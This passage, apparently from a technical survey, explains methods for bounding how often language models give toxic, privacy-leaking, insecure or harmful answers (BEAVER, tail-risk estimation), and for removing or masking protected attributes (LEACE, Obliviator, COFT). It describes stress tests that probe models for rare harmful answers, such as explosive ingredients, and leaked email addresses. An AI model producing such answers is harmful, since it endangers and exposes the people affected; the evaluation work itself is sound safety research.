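An operator who accepts a small chance of error can often reach a verdict with less computation. If seven of ten sampled answers are toxic, a Clopper-Pearson interval shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is above 34%, far over the 10% threshold. Ten answers take at most 320 forward passes, while BEAVER used an average of 538 on toxicity prompts. BEAVER's extra computation makes the verdict certain and produces a list of failing answers with their exact probabilities.

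### Why 70 billion parameters are not an obstacle

Unlike interval and linear bounds, BEAVER runs the network as it is, so depth adds no error. A larger model needs more compute for each forward pass but about the same number of them. Toxicity prompts took an average of 560 passes for the 4-billion-parameter model and 511 for the 70-billion-parameter one, and privacy prompts took 16 and 15.

On average, a code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes, with 32 prompts running at once on one H100 processor (two for the largest model). A test of 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes. The tree for a prompt needed about 5 megabytes of memory, whereas a single coefficient matrix for linear bounds on a 7-billion-parameter model would need 671 gigabytes. In the toxicity test, Detoxify took 73% of the running time, far more than the language model.

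BEAVER can avoid approximations because it covers a single prompt, but it has to build a new tree if one word of that prompt changes. Linear bounds instead cover a whole region of inputs.

The difficulty now comes from the number of answers. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10^165 possible answers of 32 tokens, but most have a negligible probability. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how many plausible next tokens a model effectively has at each step, and reports 1.28 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on science and mathematics questions. That rate gives about 1.28^16 = 52 plausible answers of 16 tokens, 2,700 of 32 tokens and 3 × 10^21 of 200 tokens. These numbers are only illustrative, because the measurement used settings that favour the most probable tokens and BEAVER's tests did not. The same study found that training a model to follow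 instructions usually divides the number of plausible next tokens by two to five, which should make such models easier to verify.

When the probability is spread over many answers, lowering the tolerance leaves fewer prompts open but takes many more forward passes. For Qwen3-4B, Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 and let every run finish. On code prompts, the average number of forward passes rose from 219 to 6,126, and the number of open prompts fell from 176 to 99. On toxicity prompts, the average rose from 82 to 4,068, and the number of open prompts fell from 118 to 95.

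Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so enumerating everything they might write is infeasible. Wadhwa and colleagues instead sampled reasoning chains and computed bounds only for the short answer after each one. In the toxicity test, 301 of the chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking concluded with a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe after only one of them, because a refusal can be worded in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance.

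In the code test, the same model drafted code that passed the oracle in 164 chains, and BEAVER certified the final answer as risky in 80 of them. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had merely stopped before the insecure line, so these cases don't show the model abandoning a safe plan.

### From 300 prompts to a population

An operator can use these verdicts to estimate the share of a whole population of prompts that BEAVER would certify as risky. The privacy population has 10,000 prompts, made from 50 requests with 200 system prompts each, and the 300 test prompts are a random sample of it. Gemma-3-12B had the fewest prompts certified as risky, 145 of 300, which gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 42.6% to 54.1% for the population share. The other models had higher counts, so the lower end of the interval is at least 42% for all five.

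As in the Lumos experiment, the only statistical uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. Since open prompts count as not risky, only the lower end of the interval also bounds the true share of risky prompts. The 42% figure holds only for privacy. For code security the lowest such value was 27%, and for toxicity the values ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

A program generated the system prompts for the privacy test by inserting sentences such as "Do not redact the email address" at random into one fixed description of a data-recovery assistant, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary use. When an answer contains a listed address, the model may have guessed it, because the five examples in the prompt can reveal how an organisation forms its addresses.

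Sampling is unnecessary when there are few enough inputs. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, derive the same kind of interval from probabilistic model checking, a method for analysing systems that move randomly between states. Their main example is a small model with a 53-token vocabulary that plans manufacturing steps for 7,840 possible parts. They computed an interval for every part outside the training and validation data. One version of the model planned every test part correctly when it always chose the most probable token, but it assigned more than 9% of its probability to plans that this method never produces.

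### Harmful answers too rare to sample

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree to compute a sound lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt, even when that probability is tiny. For an upper bound, they use statistical Clopper-Pearson intervals.

Their search targets harmful answers. They average the model's internal vectors over 64 harmful answers and over 64 harmless ones, and take the difference as a "harmful" direction. The search then prefers probable branches whose vectors point in that direction. The direction may be misleading, but this affects only how much harm the search finds. The probability of each harmful answer found is known, so the sum of these probabilities is still a valid lower bound.

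The researchers asked two models for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named one of three chemicals. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. The search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 × 10^−7 for Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and 2 × 10^−14 for Phi-4 (14 billion). At a rate of 4 × 10^−7, sampling would produce one harmful answer in 2.5 million. The search also found a rare token, "IAA", that was usually among the ten most probable and led to harmful answers once the model produced it.

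These bounds show that harmful answers are possible but not how common they are. For Phi-4, the statistical upper bound was 0.26, about 10^13 times the lower bound. The algorithm as printed also does not remove a harmful answer from the search after counting it, so it could count the same answer repeatedly. The results are sound only if the software includes this missing step.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested their own implementation of this method with the same budgets as BEAVER. On 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, the method certified 20 as risky, while BEAVER certified 47. The method can't certify any prompt as safe, because it has no sound upper bound on harm. But the comparison used the 10% threshold, so it didn't test the method on the rare events it was designed for.

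Rare harmful answers matter for widely used models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. BEAVER could still certify many of these requests as safe, because its threshold allows a failure rate of up to 10%.

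Angell and colleagues estimate these small probabilities by sampling from a version of the model that they have steered towards harm. They then weight each harmful answer by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the steered model).

With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around 10^−4. The estimates have no guaranteed limits, and they can be too low if the steered model seldom produces some kinds of harmful answer. The researchers also found that harmless-looking rewording can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a bound for one prompt may be far from the true probability for its paraphrases.

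The same idea works for copied text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) computes a lower bound on the probability that a model reproduces a passage almost word for word. It does this by following only the most probable continuations that stay close to the passage.

### Sampling settings and the oracle

Wadhwa and colleagues' main results apply to temperature 1, at which a model samples from its unmodified probabilities. Operators often use a lower temperature and exclude improbable tokens, which concentrates the probability on fewer answers. With one such combination, open code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and safe ones rose from 53 to 189. Verification also took about a quarter as many forward passes. An operator with fixed settings should therefore verify the model under those settings.

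The computed probabilities also vary slightly from run to run. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a test without changing anything, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts changed. One cause is that servers process requests in varying groups, which can change the order in which numbers are added and therefore how the results are rounded. *LLM-42*, a system from Microsoft Research, addresses this by recomputing generated tokens with the additions in a fixed order and discarding any that don't match. Without such measures, a verdict close to the threshold may differ between runs.

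As with LLMCert-B's bias detector, the oracle's mistakes affect the result. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. The oracle also judges only the first 32 tokens, so an answer that turns toxic later counts as acceptable. Simple rules can also misjudge answers. In the example with computer commands, the rule rejects "ls rm", which only lists a file named "rm". With a larger vocabulary, the same rule would accept an answer that deletes files with a different command.

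## Erasing a protected attribute, and decoding under a fairness constraint

An operator can also change how a trained model runs so that a fairness property holds by construction. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) edits the vectors inside the network to remove information about an attribute such as gender. *COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) instead restricts the choice of each token. Neither method retrains the model, and both are practical at billions of parameters. But the properties they guarantee are much weaker than fairness in the model's answers.

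### Equal averages

Let x be a vector that the model computes for a text, and let z be the group that the text is about. A linear classifier predicts z from weighted sums of the entries of x. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess about z exactly when

average of x within group z = average of x over everyone, for every group z.

A constant guess gives the same prediction for every x. A classifier beats it if its expected loss is lower. The theorem covers every loss that is convex in the classifier's scores, including the usual training losses.

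For a convex loss, the average loss over several scores is at least the loss at their average. So replacing each vector with its group's average can't raise a linear classifier's expected loss. If all groups have the same average, the classifier gives everyone the same scores after this replacement, so even then it does no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, putting a small weight on an entry where they differ lowers the standard classification loss.

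Predictions can be accurate without having a low loss, though. Suppose x is a single number. In group A it is −1 for 90% of people and 9 for the rest, and in group B it is 1 for 90% and −9 for the rest. Both averages are 0, so the theorem applies. Yet guessing A for negative numbers and B for positive ones is right 90% of the time.

The theorem also implies that every linear score has the same average in each group. The paper calls this statistical parity, a term that more often means equal rates of favourable decisions. Those rates can differ even when the averages match. In the example, a rule that accepts everyone above zero accepts 10% of group A and 90% of group B.

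### The smallest edit

LEACE makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance. The edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall average. The matrix W rescales the data so that all directions vary equally and independently, P keeps only the directions in which the group averages then differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For two groups whose averages differ by d, the formula simplifies to

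r(x) = x − d × (dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of entries varies together.

Suppose group A has the vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and group B has (1, 0) and (−1, −2), all equally common. The group averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ only in the second entry. Setting that entry to 0 would make the averages equal, but it would also delete the part of the entry that is correlated with the first. The entries have variances 1 and 2 and covariance 1, so the formula gives r(x) = (x₁, x₁), and both groups then have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1). This moves the vectors by a mean squared distance of 1, compared with 2 for setting the second entry to 0.

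The computation depends on the model's width, and on its number of parameters only when the operator runs the model to collect sample vectors. At a width of 4,096, Σ has 16.8 million entries. Inverting it takes roughly 4,096³, or 7 × 10^10, operations, about as many as running the 7-billion-parameter model on five tokens. With two groups, the edit then takes about 4 × 4,096, or 16,000, operations per token, compared with 14 billion for the forward pass.

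The averages are exactly equal only for the sample used to compute the edit. On new texts they differ slightly, and they may differ more if the texts come from another source.

### Gender in biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested the edit on BERT's vectors for short biographies, from which a linear classifier predicts each person's profession. After the edit, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, and accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates across all professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, which reversed about two thirds of the improvement.

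The theorem allows this because it concerns averages over everyone in a group, while the gap compares men and women in the same profession. The two goals can conflict. Suppose 10% of the women and 2% of the men in a dataset are nurses. A perfect classifier, which gives nurses a score of 1 and everyone else 0, has no gap in true positive rates. But its average score is 0.10 for women and 0.02 for men, so no linear classifier could produce those scores from the edited vectors.

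*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) cites several studies that found only a weak or inconsistent relationship between bias in a model's vectors and bias in its predictions. Researchers who hide an attribute in the vectors therefore still need to measure outcomes.

### Erasing at every layer

If the operator edits only one layer, the nonlinear functions in later layers may make the attribute linearly readable again. Belrose and colleagues therefore edit the input of every transformer block. They compute the edits from the first block to the last, because each edit changes the vectors that later blocks receive. Storing these vectors for 4.2 million tokens took up to 500 GB. Recomputing them at each layer avoids the storage, but the computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

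They tried this on models with 160 million to 30 billion parameters, but they erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on), not gender. For LLaMA 30B, the prediction loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.62, so the increase came from losing part-of-speech information. For Pythia 12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that predicts from token frequency alone.

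Erasure is feasible to compute at this scale, but it can ruin a model that relies on the erased information. Erasing gender might do less harm than erasing part of speech, which matters for almost every word. Belrose and colleagues leave narrower attributes to future work.

### Recovering what was erased

A nonlinear classifier may still recover the attribute. For example, if the edited values are −1 and 1 in group A and −3 and 3 in group B, both groups average zero, but a value's distance from zero shows its group.

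Even a linear classifier can reveal the attribute if it chooses among more than two labels. Ravfogel and colleagues give an example with one cluster of vectors in each quarter of the plane. Suppose group A is at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B is at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both averages are (0, 0). A classifier with the four scores

x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, −x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂

gives each of the four points a different label, and anyone who sees the label knows the group. The scores are linear, but picking the highest one is not. A language model's last step works the same way, with tens of thousands of tokens as the labels.

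The researchers confirmed this on BERT's vectors for biographies, using an earlier method of linear erasure. Classifiers with four to eight labels recovered almost all the information about gender. The researchers had trained these classifiers to reveal gender, so the result shows only that such leakage is possible. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked much less.

Suppose two groups are equally large and no linear classifier can guess a person's group with more than 52% accuracy. Then any linear two-label classifier accepts people from the two groups at rates that differ by at most 4 percentage points. But equal averages don't guarantee that linear classifiers will guess the group this poorly, as the example with −1 and 9 shows.

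### The cost of nonlinear erasure

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, try to hide an attribute from nonlinear classifiers too. Their method, Obliviator, trains small networks in several rounds to transform the vectors. The training objective penalises any statistical dependence on the attribute, linear or nonlinear, and rewards keeping the information needed for the task. The researchers then try to recover the attribute from the transformed vectors with ten nonlinear classifiers, and report the highest accuracy any of them reaches.

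With the best earlier method, attackers could still predict the attribute from BERT's vectors 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than by always guessing the larger group. Obliviator cut this margin to nearly zero. The loss in usefulness depended heavily on the data. In one experiment, the task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the attribute was whether a tweet was in African-American or Standard American English. The researchers varied how closely sentiment and dialect were linked. In the last row of the table, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones are in African-American English. The "after" columns show the results once the attackers' accuracy on the attribute had fallen to 55%.

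| Happy tweets in African-American English | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after | Gap in true positive rates before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 0.136 | 0.091 |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 0.241 | 0.105 |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 0.321 | 0.092 |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 0.382 | 0.092 |

Erasure barely reduced the classifier's accuracy when the attribute and the task were unrelated, but when they were closely linked, the classifier did only a little better than guessing. The gap shrank in every case, though it never disappeared.

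Erasure may reduce accuracy less in larger models. On the biographies, Obliviator removed gender from the vectors of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions, provided it could use the profession labels during training. Each training step took 24% longer than for BERT, although the model has more than 60 times as many parameters. Erasure took 29 minutes in total, most of it spent reducing the attackers' accuracy from 60% to chance.

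Obliviator has no guarantee comparable to LEACE's theorem, and Akbari and colleagues call one an open problem. Their tests show why failed attacks are weak evidence that an attribute has been erased. After a simpler version of the erasure, neural-network attackers predicted gender no better than chance, but another type of classifier still predicted it with about 80% accuracy.

The predicted professions also suggest that DeepSeek's vectors retain some information about gender. If the vectors were independent of gender, men and women would receive each predicted profession at the same rate, apart from sampling error. The average difference between their rates fell only from 0.0205 to 0.0120.

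Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

### Running a prompt beside its masked copy

COFT works on the model's output, so it needs the score of every possible next token but not the internal vectors. It copies the prompt and replaces the words that identify a group with mask tokens. These words come from the user's list or from a program that recognises names, nationalities and religions. At each step, the model runs on both prompts, each followed by the answer so far. COFT then blends the two sets of probabilities with the same formula as *Anchored Decoding*, giving the masked prompt a weight of λ and the original 1 − λ. In most experiments λ was about 0.6.

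COFT then discards every token whose probability is below a threshold τ in either the blend or the masked run, and samples one of the remaining tokens using the blend's probabilities.

In one of the paper's examples, police stop a Latino driver over a broken taillight, and the question is who probably got a ticket. In the table, each answer counts as a single token and τ = 0.06.

| Answer | Original prompt | Masked prompt | Blend | Allowed |
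|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the Latino driver" | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.12 | No |
| "the driver" | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.29 | Yes |
| "no one" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | Yes |
| "the pedestrian" | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | No |

With λ = 1, COFT would use only the masked prompt, so the answer could not depend on the masked words. This would give an exact form of counterfactual fairness for every swap of those words that keeps the number of tokens the same, and it would take only one run per token. But it would also lose information that the answer may need. If "Jewish" is masked in a question about a Jewish holiday, the model can't tell which holiday is meant. COFT therefore keeps some of the original prompt's influence and gives up the exact guarantee.

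Masking can also miss clues. Hiding the name "Maria" doesn't hide her gender if the next sentence begins with "She". Both runs also take the answer so far as input, so if the answer mentions the group, the masked run has that information too, and comparing the runs becomes less useful.

### What the calibration guarantees

COFT sets its threshold by split conformal prediction, a method for choosing sets of candidates that contain the correct answer with a chosen probability. The operator sets aside n calibration examples in which the correct next token is known. For each one, COFT computes how poorly that token fits:

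s = 1 − min(probability in the blend, probability in the masked run).

For an error rate α, the method sorts these scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With n = 99 examples and α = 0.10, this is the 90th score. If that score is 0.94, the threshold τ is 1 − 0.94 = 0.06.

Now consider a new case. The method assumes that it is exchangeable with the calibration examples, which means that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so with probability at least 90% it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. The guarantee is therefore

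P(the correct next token is among the allowed tokens) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof makes no assumptions about the model, and the calibration needs only forward passes and sorting, so the method works for models of any size. But the guarantee covers only keeping the correct token, not excluding biased ones, so a system that allowed the whole vocabulary would satisfy it. If the calibration texts are biased, the "correct" token may be the biased one.

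The probability is also an average over contexts. If the allowed set contains the correct token 95% of the time in nine tenths of contexts and 45% of the time in the other tenth, the average is still 90%. That other tenth could be the prompts that mention a minority group.

A second theorem comes closer to fairness. It limits how much the blend and the masked run can differ once both choose only among the allowed tokens. The bound is

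√(D/2) / τ,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In the taillight example, this comes to about 2.5, which says nothing because the difference can never exceed 1. The actual difference is about 0.004. The proof divides by τ, the least probability that the allowed tokens could have in total. Dividing by their actual total in the blend, 0.55, would also be valid and would lower the bound to 0.27.

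Exchangeability is a demanding assumption because it requires the calibration texts to come from COFT itself, with the same sampling settings and kinds of prompt as in later use. This creates a further difficulty, because text that COFT generates has no correct next token.

Fayyazi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for when the mix of contexts changes after calibration. If no context is more than ρ times as likely in use as it was in calibration, the error rate is at most ρα. On prompts about new topics, they estimated ρ at 1.4, which limits the error rate to 14% when α is 0.10, and they measured 13%. An attacker who chooses the prompts can make ρ as large as they like, and with the same α, the limit reaches 100% at ρ = 10 and no longer guarantees anything.

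### Less bias for a second forward pass

Fayyazi and colleagues tested COFT on six open models, from 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2 to Mixtral-8x7B. Five measures of bias, including stereotyped answers, toxic text and unequal hiring decisions, fell by 25% to 54%. For LLaMA-2-13B, the share of biased answers on BBQ, a set of questions designed to elicit stereotypes, fell from 0.27 to 0.14. The same model's accuracy fell from 47.9% to 47.5% on school mathematics problems, and it fell by 0.1 percentage points on three other tasks.

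The blending, which the conformal guarantee doesn't cover, probably contributed more to these results than the calibrated threshold. LLaMA-2-13B's average bias score was 0.129 with the full method, 0.149 without the threshold and 0.171 without the blending.

COFT roughly doubles the arithmetic, since every token needs a second forward pass. But the GPUs ran both passes together, and LLaMA-2-13B slowed only from 120 to 108 tokens per second, or about 10%. Elsewhere the paper reports slowdowns of 10% to 25%. A server with no spare capacity would slow down more.

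### From one token to a whole answer

Like the per-turn guarantees for conversations, a guarantee for each token weakens quickly over a whole answer. At 95% per token and with independent errors, all 100 allowed sets in a 100-token answer contain the correct token with probability

0.95^100 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

At the 90% level used in the experiments, the figure is 0.003%. Errors may well cluster in a few difficult answers, leaving more answers error-free, but this isn't guaranteed. Without assuming independence, Fayyazi and colleagues can prove only that an answer of T tokens has no errors with probability at least 1 − Tα. With α = 0.05, this bound reaches zero at 20 tokens.

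A stricter error rate for each token would help, but guaranteeing 95% over 100 tokens would require α = 0.0005, and so at least 1,999 calibration examples for each threshold. Each threshold would also have to be low enough to admit almost every correct token, however improbable.

The operator can instead calibrate on whole answers and score each one by its worst-fitting token. The conformal argument then covers complete answers directly, and in a test with LLaMA-2-13B the error rate stayed slightly below its target. But most long texts contain at least one surprising word, so this threshold would also have to be very low and would exclude few tokens, biased or not.
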